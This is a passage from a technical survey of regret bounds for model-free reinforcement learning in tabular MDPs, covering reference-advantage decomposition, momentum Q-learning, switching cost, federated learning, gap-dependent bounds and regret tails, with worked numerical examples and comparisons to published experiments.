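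Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, turned this into an algorithm called UCB-Advantage. They write the optimal value as

$$V^*=V^{\mathrm{ref}}+(V^*-V^{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $V^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a rough estimate of $V^*$, too high by at most some small $\beta$. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Learn $V^{\mathrm{ref}}$ and freeze it.
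2. For each state, action and step, average $V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s')$ over all past visits.
3. Average the remainder, $V(s')-V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s')$, over recent visits only, where $V$ is the learner's current estimate.
4. Add the two averages, the reward and a bonus.

The average in line 2 uses many samples, none of them stale. The average in line 3 uses few samples, but the remainder is at most $\beta$, so its noise is also small. Suppose $H=10$, $\beta=1/\sqrt{10}$ and a pair has had 1,000 visits, with the last 100 counted as recent. Averaging the whole value over recent visits leaves an error of order $10/\sqrt{100}=1$. Splitting the value into a reference and a remainder leaves errors of order $10/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$ for the reference and $0.32/\sqrt{100}\approx0.03$ for the remainder.

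(The paper calls the remainder an "advantage", though it concedes in a footnote that "disadvantage" would be more accurate because the remainder is never positive.) The idea comes from variance reduction in numerical optimization. Aaron Sidford and colleagues had used it in 2018 for learning with a simulator, where the learner can compute a good reference first.

An online learner can't do that, since some states may be almost impossible to reach. UCB-Advantage therefore learns the reference while collecting reward. It divides the visits to each state, action and step into stages. The first stage has $H$ visits, and each later stage is about $1+1/H$ times as long as the one before. The learner changes an estimate only at the end of a stage, and "recent" means the stage that has just ended. For $H=10$, an estimate changes 28 times in its first 1,000 visits, while UCB-H would change it 1,000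 times.

Stages also simplify the regret proof. A visit in a stage of length $e$ has weight $1/e$ in the next estimate, which then stays in use for at most about $(1+1/H)e$ visits, so each visit's total weight in later estimates is at most $1+1/H$. The learning rate of UCB-H gives the same bound, but deriving it with stages requires no telescoping sum.

At the end of each stage, the learner computes one estimate directly from the stage's samples and another from the reference and remainder. It keeps the minimum of these two estimates and the old value. All three are upper bounds with high probability, so their minimum is too. The direct estimate is needed at the start, when $V^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $H$ everywhere and splitting the value into reference and remainder does not help.

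The learner doesn't know $V^*$, so it can't decide when to freeze the reference by measuring the error of its estimate. Zhang, Zhou and Ji prove that, at any given step of the episode, the learner's estimate exceeds $V^*$ by $\beta$ or more in at most $O(SAH^5\iota/\beta^2)$ episodes. If a state has been visited more times than that at the same step, the error was below $\beta$ on at least one visit, and it still is, because the estimates never rise. The algorithm therefore freezes the reference value for each state and step after this number of visits. With $\beta=1/\sqrt H$ and the usual $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$, that means 50 million visits to a single state at a single step, before constants and logarithms.

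The resulting regret bound is

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^8S^2A^{3/2}T^{1/4}\big).$$

The first term matches the lower bound up to logarithms, which no earlier model-free algorithm had achieved. The second term grows more slowly but is much larger at first. Setting the two equal gives $T^{1/4}=H^7S^{3/2}A$, so the *burn-in*, the number of steps before the first term dominates, is $S^6A^4H^{28}$. (Some later papers print $A^3$ in places, but the bound gives $A^4$.) In the example, this is about $6\times10^{36}$ steps, which would take about $2\times10^{20}$ years to simulate at a billion steps per second.

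### Freezing the reference earlier

UCB-Advantage waits so long because its waiting time covers the worst case for every state. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, base the waiting time on the data instead. Their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, keeps a second set of estimates, which are lower bounds on the optimal values. These estimates start at 0, and their update subtracts the bonus from the target instead of adding it.

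The true value of each state then lies between a lower and an upper estimate, both available to the learner. Once they differ by at most $\beta$, the upper estimate is at most $\beta$ too high, and the learner freezes it as the reference. Until then, the reference follows the current upper estimate, so it becomes useful well before it is final.

The regret bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^6SA)$, and the burn-in falls to $SAH^{10}$. With the same numbers, the burn-in is $5\times10^{11}$ steps, or about eight minutes on the imaginary computer. Memory is still of order $SAH$, since storing the lower confidence bounds takes only one more table.

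A reference with an error of about 1 is good enough for this rate. The variances over an episode add up to at most order $H^2$, so the average variance per step is at most order $H$, and the typical error of the reference part is $\sqrt{H/t}$. If the reference has an error of $\beta$, the remainder has a range of $\beta$ and is estimated from about $t/H$ recent samples, so its error is $\beta\sqrt{H/t}$. The two errors are equal when $\beta=1$, so a more accurate reference would reduce their total by no more than half.

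*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) adapts the decomposition to problems that never reset.

### Correcting old values with momentum

UCBMQ, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues that adds a momentum term to Q-learning, reaches the optimal rate by another route. Leaving out the bonus, which the learner adds separately, the update after the $t$-th visit is

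$$Q\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\big[r+V(s')\big]+\eta\big[V(s')-W(s')\big],$$

with $\alpha\approx1/t$ and $\eta\approx H/t$. $W$ is a running average of the value functions that went into this entry of the table, so it records how outdated the entry is. If the estimate for $s'$ has fallen since then, the last bracket is negative and pulls $Q$ down towards what it would have been with recent values.

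The momentum rate is as large as UCB-H's learning rate, which would normally bring back the noise. But UCB-H's learning rate multiplies the whole value, while the momentum rate multiplies only the difference between $V$ and $W$, which shrinks to zero as the estimates converge.

The regret bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^4SA)$, with a burn-in of $SAH^6$, or 50 million steps in the example. This is one ten-thousandth of the burn-in for Q-EarlySettled-Advantage. However, each entry has its own $W$, which holds a value for every possible next state, so the algorithm stores $S^2AH$ numbers. Li and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't count as model-free under the usual definition. Updating $W$ also takes about $S$ operations per step.

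### Changing the policy less often

Deploying a new policy can be expensive even when computing it takes little computation. The *switching cost* is the number of times the learner changes its policy. Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, UCB-H and UCB-B may all change the policy after every episode.

The lazy-update algorithm of Bai and colleagues was the first to address this for Q-learning. It refreshes each entry of the copy it acts on about $2H^2\log K$ times. Over $SAH$ entries the switching cost is of order $SAH^3\log T$, and the regret is the same as for UCB-B. The stages of UCB-Advantage grow by a fraction of $1/H$, so its switching cost is only $O(SAH^2\log T)$. (Both papers use a stricter count, which adds up the states and steps at which the chosen action changes. The bounds hold for either count.)

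*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) combines rare switching with an early-frozen reference. Its algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-LowCost, works in rounds and keeps the policy fixed during each one. A round ends when the number of new visits to some state-action pair at some step reaches about $1/(H(H+1))$ of its earlier visits, which is under 1% for $H=10$. At first, when visit counts are small, a single episode is enough to end a round.

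Its switching cost is at most $2C+4C\log(T/C)$ with $C=H^2(H+1)SA$, if $T$ is not very small. For the example with $5\times10^{11}$ steps, the bound is about 3.6 million changes in 50 billion episodes, or an average of one every 14,000 episodes.

The combination makes the regret proof harder. The weight of a visit depends on how many more visits the round will contain, and the final reference depends on data that arrive later. The noise terms no longer have mean zero given the past, so the standard martingale inequalities don't apply. Li and colleagues had dealt with the reference by covering the set of functions it could be, which added a logarithmic factor to the regret bound.

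Zhang, Zheng and Xue replace the reference in the proof with the current reference capped at $V^*+\beta$. The learner couldn't compute this capped version, but the proof only requires it to depend solely on the past and to match the real reference once that is frozen. The replacement leaves only the weights to deal with and removes the extra logarithm. The technique comes from *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning using Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2024), which uses it to prove smaller regret when the best action is clearly better than the others.

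The bounds for all these algorithms, without constants or logarithmic factors in the regret, are:

| Algorithm | Regret | Steps before the optimal rate applies | Switching cost | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-H | $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$ | never | up to $K$ | $SAH$ |
| UCB-B | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}+\sqrt{H^9S^3A^3}$ | never | up to $K$ | $SAH$ |
| UCB-B with lazy updates | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}+\sqrt{H^9S^3A^3}$ | never | $SAH^3\log T$ | $SAH$ |
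| UCB-Advantage | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^8S^2A^{3/2}T^{1/4}$ | $S^6A^4H^{28}$ | $SAH^2\log T$ | $SAH$ |
| UCBMQ | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^4SA$ | $SAH^6$ | up to $K$ | $S^2AH$ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^6SA$ | $SAH^{10}$ | up to $K$ | $SAH$ |
| Q-EarlySettled-LowCost | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}+H^6SA$ | $SAH^{10}$ | $SAH^3\log T$ | $SAH$ |

A regret bound with an optimal first term can still be larger than one without it over a run of realistic length. After a billion steps in the example, the bound is 22 million for UCB-H, 52 million for Q-EarlySettled-Advantage and 2.7 million for UCBMQ. For UCB-Advantage it is $2\times10^{13}$, although regret can't exceed a billion in that time. The bound for Q-EarlySettled-Advantage falls below UCB-H's after about 6 billion steps, and the bound for UCB-Advantage falls below UCB-H's after about $10^{33}$.

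### Experiments below the burn-in

These figures are upper bounds, and an algorithm may do much better than its bound. Zhang, Zheng and Xue compared Q-EarlySettled-LowCost with UCB-H, UCB-B, the lazy versions of both, UCB-Advantage and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage on two problems. The smaller one had 3 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, and ran for 300,000 episodes. The larger one had 10 states, 5 actions and 7 steps per episode, and ran for 2 million. They drew the rewards and transition probabilities uniformly at random and ran every algorithm ten times.

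Q-EarlySettled-LowCost had the lowest regret on both problems. Its regret and switching cost each levelled off when divided by the logarithm of the number of episodes, so both were growing about logarithmically by the end.

The runs were far too short to test the advertised rate. They lasted 1.5 million steps on the smaller problem and 14 million on the larger, while $SAH^{10}$ is about 59 million and 14 billion, respectively. The experimenters also set $\iota=1$, which makes the bonuses much smaller than the theorem requires. Exploration was easy because, with random transition probabilities, a learner soon reaches every state whatever it does. The results are encouraging for the algorithm on small problems of this kind, but they provide little evidence about problems like the combination lock, where a learner has to find a long sequence of correct actions.

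### Many agents sharing what they learn

Several learners that face copies of the same problem can explore in parallel. Zhang, Zhou and Ji show that a version of UCB-Advantage on $M$ machines finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after $\tilde O(H^2SA+H^3SA/(\varepsilon^2M))$ episodes per machine. In the example with $\varepsilon=1$, the two terms are 5,000 and $50{,}000/M$. They are equal with ten machines, and adding more helps much less.

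In *federated* Q-learning, a central server sends the agents the current policy and value estimates, and each agent collects episodes with that policy. At the end of the round, each agent returns its visit counts, rewards and a few sums of next-state values to the server, so the agents don't send each other their raw experience. The federated version of Q-EarlySettled-LowCost ends the round for all agents once any of them has enough new visits to some state-action pair. Agents may work at different speeds, but they must all face the same transition probabilities and rewards.

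If $T$ is now the number of steps per agent, the total regret of all $M$ agents is

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{MH^2SAT}+H^6SA+MH^5SA\big).$$

The first term is the regret a single learner would have after $MT$ steps, so communicating only between rounds adds almost no regret. Each agent's share of the regret is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$ than if it had learned alone, so with 100 agents it is a tenth as large.

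Zhang, Zheng and Xue give the burn-in as $MSAH^{10}$ steps per agent, compared with $MS^3A^2H^{12}$ for FedQ-Advantage, the best earlier algorithm of this type. Their own bound implies a shorter burn-in, because its first term is the largest once $T$ exceeds both $SAH^{10}/M$ and $MSAH^8$. With ten agents in the example, that is $5\times10^{10}$ steps each instead of $5\times10^{12}$, again ignoring logarithms.

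Communication grows only logarithmically with $T$, but its other factors are large. There are up to about $MH^3SA\log T$ rounds, each involving about $MHS$ numbers, for a total of order $M^2H^4S^2A\log T$. In experiments with ten agents on the same two random problems, the algorithm had lower regret than FedQ-Advantage and two simpler federated methods.

### What a stored model still buys

Model-based learners reached the optimal rate first, with UCBVI in 2017. UCBVI also has a burn-in, because its bound has a second term with a factor of $S^2$. Li and colleagues give this term as $H^4S^2A$, but Ménard and colleagues give it as $H^3S^2A$. The first version implies a burn-in of $S^3AH^6$ steps, which is 5 billion in the example, and the second implies $S^3AH^4$ steps, which is 50 million.

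Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the burn-in altogether. They modified a model-based algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation and proved that, with probability at least $1-p$, its regret is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{H^3SAK\log^5(SAHK/p)},\;HK\Big\}$$

for every number of episodes from 1 upwards. Up to logarithms, no algorithm can have a better guarantee of this kind, since the lower bound has the same form. Earlier proofs paid with the extra $S^2$ for the dependence between a model-based learner's values and its recorded transitions. The new proof avoids this cost, so it also covers runs that are too short to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

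A guarantee with "no burn-in" can still be uninformative for many episodes. The bound $HK$ is trivial, because no learner can lose more than $H$ per episode, and the other expression is smaller only when $K$ exceeds $SAH\log^5(SAHK/p)$. In the example with $p=0.01$ and a constant of 1, that takes about 25 billion episodes, or 250 billion steps, nearly all of it due to the fifth power of the logarithm. The burn-in figures for the Q-learning algorithms leave out their logarithms, so comparing them directly with this number would make Q-learning look better than it should.

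Storing a model therefore now gives a better rate only for short runs, where that rate is optimal. The model can take up to $S^2AH$ numbers to store. The same difference between methods appears even in the easier setting with a simulator. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, only model-based methods had eliminated the burn-in there, and every model-free method with the optimal rate still had a large one.

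## Smaller regret when the best action is clearly better

The $\sqrt T$ lower bound relies on problems that get harder as the run gets longer. On a fixed problem the learner can eventually tell the best action from the rest, and its regret then grows only like $\log T$, as it does for UCB1 on a fixed bandit.

### Gaps and visits

The *suboptimality gap* of an action is the expected loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

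$$\Delta_h(s,a)=V_h^*(s)-Q_h^*(s,a).$$

In the two-step example, going left at the start is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.76, so left has a gap of 0.16. At the second step, going right has a gap of 1 in the rich state and 0.1 in the poor one. The best action in each state has a gap of zero. The smallest positive gap, $\Delta_{\min}$, is 0.1.

A policy's shortfall equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. The first action contributes its own gap, and the rest of the shortfall comes from the next state onward, where the same reasoning applies. A learner who always goes right loses nothing at the start and an average of $0.7\times1+0.3\times0.1=0.73$ after that. This equals the difference between the best policy's value, 0.76, and this policy's value, 0.03.

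Adding up over all episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h,s,a}\Delta_h(s,a)\,N_h(s,a)\Big],$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The identity holds for every learning algorithm, optimistic or not. To bound the regret, it is enough to bound the number of visits to each bad action.

### Why an optimistic learner makes few mistakes

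As in a bandit, an optimistic learner takes a bad action only if that action's estimated value is at least the true value of the best action, here $V_h^*(s)$. Every mistake therefore requires overestimating the bad action's value by at least the gap between its true value and $V_h^*(s)$.

At the last step of an episode, with fixed rewards, the overestimate comes only from the bonuses and is at most $2b_t$ after $t$ visits. With $c=1$, it drops below the gap $\Delta$ after about $4H^3\iota/\Delta^2$ visits. In the two-step example with $\iota=20$, the learner may go right up to 64,000 times in the poor state, losing 6,400 in total reward. In the rich state, the limit is 640 visits, for a total loss of 640. The smaller gap allows a larger total loss because the number of visits grows like $1/\Delta^2$ while the loss per visit shrinks only like $\Delta$. The length of the run affects these limits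 only through the logarithm $\iota$.

Earlier steps are harder to analyse, because an action's estimate can stay too high as long as the estimates for later states are too high, however often the learner has tried the action itself. Yang, Yang and Du (2020), in *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, found a way to count the mistakes anyway. Fix a step $h$ and pick out any $C$ episodes. The argument behind the $\sqrt T$ bound also applies to these episodes alone, and it limits their total overestimate at step $h$ to about $\sqrt{H^5SAC\iota}$, leaving out a smaller term. Now pick the episodes in which the overestimate lies between $x$ and $2x$. Their total is at least $xC$, and therefore

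$$xC\lesssim\sqrt{H^5SAC\iota}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C\lesssim\frac{H^5SA\iota}{x^2}.$$

None of these episodes loses more than $2x$ at this step, so together they lose at most about $H^5SA\iota/x$. The proof repeats the count for $x=\Delta_{\min}$, $2\Delta_{\min}$, $4\Delta_{\min}$ and so on up to $H$. The loss halves each time, so the whole series is at most twice its first term. (Counting all mistakes in one batch would have left $\Delta_{\min}^2$ in the denominator.) Adding over the $H$ steps gives an expected regret of

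$$O\Big(\frac{H^6SA\log(SAT)}{\Delta_{\min}}\Big).$$

This was the first logarithmic bound for a model-free algorithm. It applies to UCB-H exactly as Jin and colleagues wrote it, with the failure probability set to $1/T$. The algorithm doesn't use $\Delta_{\min}$ or assume that the gaps are large, and the $\sqrt T$ guarantee still holds.

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, had already proved a lower bound. For any choice of first-step gaps, there is a problem on which every reasonable learner's regret eventually reaches the order of $\log T$ times the sum of $H^2/\Delta$ over the bad first actions. Compared with this lower bound, the bound of Yang and colleagues has nearly the right dependence on $S$, $A$ and $T$ when most bad actions have gaps close to $\Delta_{\min}$, but it has an extra factor of $H^4$.

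Because of those powers, the gap-dependent bound falls below $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$ only when $T$ exceeds $H^8SA/\Delta_{\min}^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $H=S=A=5$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, the gap-dependent bound is 3.9 million, and the $\sqrt T$ bound exceeds this only after $9.8\times10^8$ steps. Including the logarithms raises the crossover to about $5\times10^{10}$ steps.

### Using the variance

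*Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning using Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2024) extended the analysis to UCB-Advantage and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, whose bonuses depend on estimated variances. Write $\sigma^2_{\max}$ for the largest variance of the next state's optimal value, over all states, actions and steps, and $\beta$ for the accuracy at which the learner freezes its reference values. For a slightly modified Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, the expected regret is at most of order

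$$\frac{(\sigma^2_{\max}+\beta^2H)H^3SA\log(SAT)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{H^7SA\log^2(SAT)}{\beta}.$$

The variance can be as large as order $H^2$. In that case, with $\beta=1$, the first term is $H^5SA\log(SAT)/\Delta_{\min}$, which is smaller than the older bound by a factor of $H$. The second term doesn't depend on the gaps and can cancel this improvement. With $H=S=A=5$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, the second term is larger than the first even without its additional logarithm, and with the logarithms included, the newer bound is weaker than the older one. The improvement remains when the smallest gap is very small.

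In a deterministic problem $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is zero, and setting $\beta$ proportional to $\Delta_{\min}^{1/3}$, which requires knowing $\Delta_{\min}$ in advance, gives regret that grows only like $\Delta_{\min}^{-1/3}$. A learner that knows the problem is deterministic can do better still. By the counting argument for the combination lock, its regret is at most $SAH(H+1)/2$ regardless of the gaps.

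Clear gaps also make the policy change less often. If every state has a single best action at each step, the leading term of UCB-Advantage's switching cost falls from $H^2SA\log T$ to $H^2S\log T$, because each entry for a suboptimal action adds only about $\log\log T$.

### Each action's own gap

A bound with $SA/\Delta_{\min}$ uses the smallest gap in the problem for every action. If the two actions in the poor state differed by 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the bound would be a thousand times larger, even though choosing the worse one would lose almost no reward.

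In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues proved a finer bound for UCB-H in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*. Write $G$ for the sum of $1/\Delta_h(s,a)$ over all combinations of state, action and step in which the action is bad, and $Z_{\mathrm{opt}}$ for the set of combinations in which it is optimal. In its simpler form, the bound is

$$O\Big(H^5\Big(G+\frac{|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|}{\Delta_{\min}}\Big)\log(SAT)+SAH^3\Big).$$

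The set $Z_{\mathrm{opt}}$ has at least $HS$ members, one for every state and step.

Optimal actions appear in the regret bound, even though taking one adds no regret, because their estimates enter the targets of earlier steps. As long as the learner overestimates a good action in a later state, it also overestimates the bad actions that lead there.

The proof starts with a single bad action. The gap times the number of visits is at most the total overestimate over those visits, which consists of bonuses and of errors inherited from later steps:

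$$\Delta N\le(\text{inherited errors})+H+16\sqrt{H^3N\iota}.$$

The last term grows more slowly than the left-hand side, so solving for $\Delta N$ gives

$$\Delta N\le\frac{256H^3\iota}{\Delta}+2H+2\,(\text{inherited errors}).$$

The inherited errors come from good and bad actions at later steps, and here the proof departs from the earlier one. Yang and colleagues had used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality on all $SA$ pairs together, which is tight only if the visits are spread evenly. In fact the learner makes nearly all its visits to good actions and only about $\log T$ visits to each bad one. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to the good actions on their own, so the number of good actions takes the place of $SA$. For the bad actions they use

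$$\sum\sqrt N=\sum\frac{1}{\sqrt\Delta}\sqrt{\Delta N}\le\sqrt{\sum\frac1\Delta}\cdot\sqrt{\sum\Delta N}.$$

The last sum is the quantity they are trying to bound, but only for later steps, so they can work backwards from step $H$.

In the full version of the bound, each step has its own smallest gap, which multiplies only the number of good actions at later steps. A tiny gap at the last step therefore affects only its own term in $G$. If every gap equals $\Delta_{\min}$, the bound is again $H^6SA/\Delta_{\min}$.

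The best model-based bound that Zhang and colleagues cite has $H^2$ in place of $H^5$ in both gap-dependent terms. It also has a term of order $SAH^4\max(S,H)$, which is large when there are many states. The algorithm also has to store a model.

### A cost of optimistic estimates

The $|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|/\Delta_{\min}$ term is at least of order $S/\Delta_{\min}$ and has no counterpart in bandit bounds. Simchowitz and Jamieson showed that the usual optimistic algorithms can't avoid it.

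Their problem has two steps and two actions. Going left at the first step sends the learner to a random state in one group of $n$ states, and going right sends it to a random state in another group of $n$ states. In each of these states, one action gives a noisy reward and the other gives nothing. The noisy reward averages $1/2$ in the left group and $1/2+\epsilon$ in the right group. Going left at the first step therefore has a gap of $\epsilon$, while every other suboptimal action has a gap of at least $1/2$. The sum of $1/\Delta$ is only of order $n+1/\epsilon$.

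The learner stops going left only once its estimate for left falls below $1/2+\epsilon$. That estimate is an average of the values of $n$ states, and the learner adds a separate bonus in each. After $N$ moves left, each state has had about $N/n$ visits, so its value is too high by about $\sqrt{n/N}$. These errors don't cancel in the average because they are all upward. The learner has to go left about $n/\epsilon^2$ times before the excess drops below $\epsilon$, which adds about $n/\epsilon$ to its regret.

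With $n=20$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is 20 million moves to the left and a regret of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Someone who already knew the best second-step actions could average the rewards that follow a move to the left. That would take about a million moves and give a regret of 1,000.

Simchowitz and Jamieson give the proof for model-based algorithms and say that it extends to Q-learning. The same mechanism applies because the targets of UCB-H also contain next-state values with their own bonuses. When each state has only a few optimal actions, the fine-grained bound for UCB-H matches this lower bound up to powers of $H$ and logarithmic factors.

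The learner needs this many moves because it gives each later state its own upper bound and then averages these bounds. In principle, a learner could instead put a single upper bound on the average return after going left. That learner would still be optimistic and would need only about $1/\epsilon^2$ moves. But this return depends on the learner's actions at the second step, so it would first have to know the right actions there.

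### AMB and its repair

Xu, Ma and Du (2021), in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap*, designed the model-free algorithm AMB around this observation. It works as follows:

1. Keep an upper and a lower bound on every Q-value, and discard an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.
2. Call a state *decided* when only one action is left, and take that action there.
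3. In an undecided state, take the remaining action with the widest interval between its bounds.
4. To build a target, add up the actual rewards for as long as the episode passes through decided states. At the first undecided state, stop and add the stored estimate of its value.

In the two-group problem, the second-step gaps are large, so the learner soon finds the best action in those states. After that, each move left gives one complete sample of the return, and the target no longer includes the bonuses of the $n$ states.

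Line 3 replaces the optimistic choice of action. A learner that always took the action with the highest upper bound would try the others too rarely to narrow their intervals and discard them. Choosing at random among the remaining actions is worse because it can lead to exponential regret.

AMB's stated bound has $|Z_{\mathrm{mul}}|/\Delta_{\min}$ in place of $|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|/\Delta_{\min}$, where $Z_{\mathrm{mul}}$ contains only the optimal actions that tie with another optimal action. This term is zero if every state has a single best action. Xu and colleagues also proved that no consistent algorithm can avoid extra regret from ties. An MDP can encode a bandit with about $SA$ arms, one of them slightly better than the rest. In a state that leads only to equally poor arms, all actions tie, so their gaps are zero and the sum of $1/\Delta$ excludes them, but the learner still has to try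 them to rule out the better arm.

Zhang and colleagues found two faults in AMB that invalidate the proof of its upper bound. First, AMB truncates estimates inside the update. They moved the truncation to the state values, as in UCB-H. Second, the original proof separately bounds the noise in the two parts of a target, the rewards collected in decided states and the stored value at the stopping point, without accounting for the randomness of where the target stops. The noise terms then don't have mean zero given the past, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality doesn't apply.

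The two-step example shows why it is better to treat the reward and stored parts of the target together. Suppose the learner has decided the rich state but not the poor one, whose stored value is correct. After a move right from the start, the reward part is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.7. The stored part is 0.2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.06. When the learner decides the poor state as well, the averages change to 0.76 and 0, but their sum stays at 0.76.

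The proof for the repaired algorithm, Refined AMB, shows that the sum of the two parts is an unbiased estimate of $Q^*$ and applies the concentration inequality once, to that sum, which also halves the bonus. This establishes the bound Xu and colleagues sought, so the $S/\Delta_{\min}$ regret is avoidable when best actions are unique.

The saving is visible in a problem with $H=S=A=5$ and one best action for each state and step. Of the 100 bad combinations of state, action and step, suppose that one has a gap of 0.1 and the rest have a gap of 1. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

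| Algorithm and analysis | Bound | Steps before it falls below $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$ |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-H, Yang and colleagues | 3.9 million | 980 million |
| UCB-H, Zhang and colleagues | 1.1 million | 81 million |
| Refined AMB, Zhang and colleagues | 0.34 million | 7.4 million |

### UCB-H wins the experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared UCB-H, AMB and Refined AMB with a fourth algorithm, ULCB-Hoeffding. It keeps AMB's intervals and its rule for choosing actions but uses ordinary one-step targets, and it has the same regret bounds as UCB-H. Zhang and colleagues tested four problem sizes. The smallest had 2 steps, 3 states and 3 actions and ran for 100,000 episodes, and the largest had 10 steps, 15 states and 10 actions and ran for 20 million. At each size they drew one problem with random rewards and transition probabilities and ran every algorithm on it ten times.

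UCB-H did best overall. Refined AMB and ULCB-Hoeffding were about equal, and the original AMB was worst. Regret divided by the logarithm of the number of episodes levelled off for every algorithm except the original AMB.

This reverses the order of the bounds, but the problems weren't of the kind on which optimism leads to high regret. None of them resembles the two-group construction, where one small gap comes before many states with large gaps. AMB was also at a disadvantage, because treating the two parts separately requires a bonus twice as large as the others use.

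The experiments also don't test the logarithmic bound itself, because the regret curves flattened long before the theory could explain it. The largest problem has at least 150 optimal combinations of state, action and step, so the term with $|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|$ in the fine-grained bound is at least $1.5\times10^7/\Delta_{\min}$ even without logarithms. Total regret in a run on this problem can't exceed $2\times10^8$, so the bound is informative only if the smallest of more than a thousand random gaps exceeds 0.075. The experiments also used $\iota=1$, whereas the theorem with $p=0.01$ would require bonuses about 11 times as large.

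### Very bad runs

Expected regret is an average over runs, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million in regret adds only 1 to it. Yang and colleagues use this in their proof by assuming the worst possible regret whenever the confidence bounds fail, which happens with probability at most $1/T$. A high-probability bound isn't much more informative, since it gives a level that regret rarely exceeds but doesn't limit how far a bad run can exceed it.

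Fan and Glynn showed in 2024 that when a bandit algorithm is tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, the distribution of its regret can have extremely heavy tails, so huge losses are much more likely than under a bell curve.

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability of every level of regret at once. Their Q-learning algorithm is UCB-H with a larger bonus,

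$$b_t=4\sqrt{\frac{H^3\big(\ln(2SAHK)+\mu K^\alpha\big)}{t}},$$

where the user chooses $\mu>0$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and has to know $K$ in advance. All episodes start in the same state. For any $x$ above a baseline $m$, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(\text{Regret}(K)\ge x\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{(x-m)^2}{H^3K}\Big)+e^{-\mu K^\alpha},$$

with $m$ of order $SAH^6\big(\ln(SAHK)+\mu K^\alpha\big)/\Delta_{\min}$.

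The first term accounts for ordinary randomness in the transitions. With $H=5$ and a million episodes, it becomes small once regret exceeds the baseline by a few times 11,000. The second term is the chance that the confidence bounds fail. It doesn't depend on $x$, so the bound on the probability of very large regret never drops below it.

Larger bonuses reduce this second term but raise the baseline. With $S=A=H=5$ and a million episodes, setting $\mu K^\alpha=\ln K\approx14$ gives roughly the usual bonus and a failure probability of one in a million. With $\alpha=1/2$ and $\mu=1$ instead, the failure probability falls to $e^{-1000}$, but the bonuses are 5.5 times as large and the baseline is 31 times as high. The bound on expected regret rises with the baseline, and for any fixed $\alpha>0$ it grows like $K^\alpha$ instead of $\log K$.

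Both quantities in this trade-off are upper bounds, so the theorem doesn't prove that a typical run gets worse or that disastrous runs become rarer. The constants are also very large. With $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$ in the same problem, the baseline drops below the trivial limit of $HK$ only after about $4\times10^{11}$ episodes with the usual bonus, and after about $5\times10^{19}$ with $\alpha=1/2$.

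## Problems that never reset

Many decision problems have no episodes. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Xie, 2023) gives resource allocation in data centres and congestion control on the internet as examples. These systems run continuously, and each decision affects the state in which the controller makes the next one.

The regret proof for UCB-H relies on the environment restarting every $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step of an episode, and an error passes back at most $H$ times. A bad action also loses at most $H$ in reward, because its effects end with the episode.

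Without restarts, the number of steps left is always the same, so the learner needs only one table, with an entry for each state-action pair. It computes the targets for that table from the table itself, so an error can pass from entry to entry indefinitely unless something makes it shrink.

### Discounted rewards

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a reward $i$ steps from now counts $\gamma^i$ times as much as an immediate one, so no policy is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this limit is 10, and a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. Discounting also shrinks errors, because an error in the next state's value is multiplied by $\gamma$ when it enters the current estimate.

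Sample complexity also needs a new definition. A learner may spend a million steps in one region and then arrive in another that it has never seen, so no number of steps guarantees a good policy from then on. The *sample complexity of exploration* instead counts mistakes along the whole run. It is the number of steps $t$ at which

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t)<V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_t$ is everything the learner will do from step $t$ on, including what it has yet to learn.

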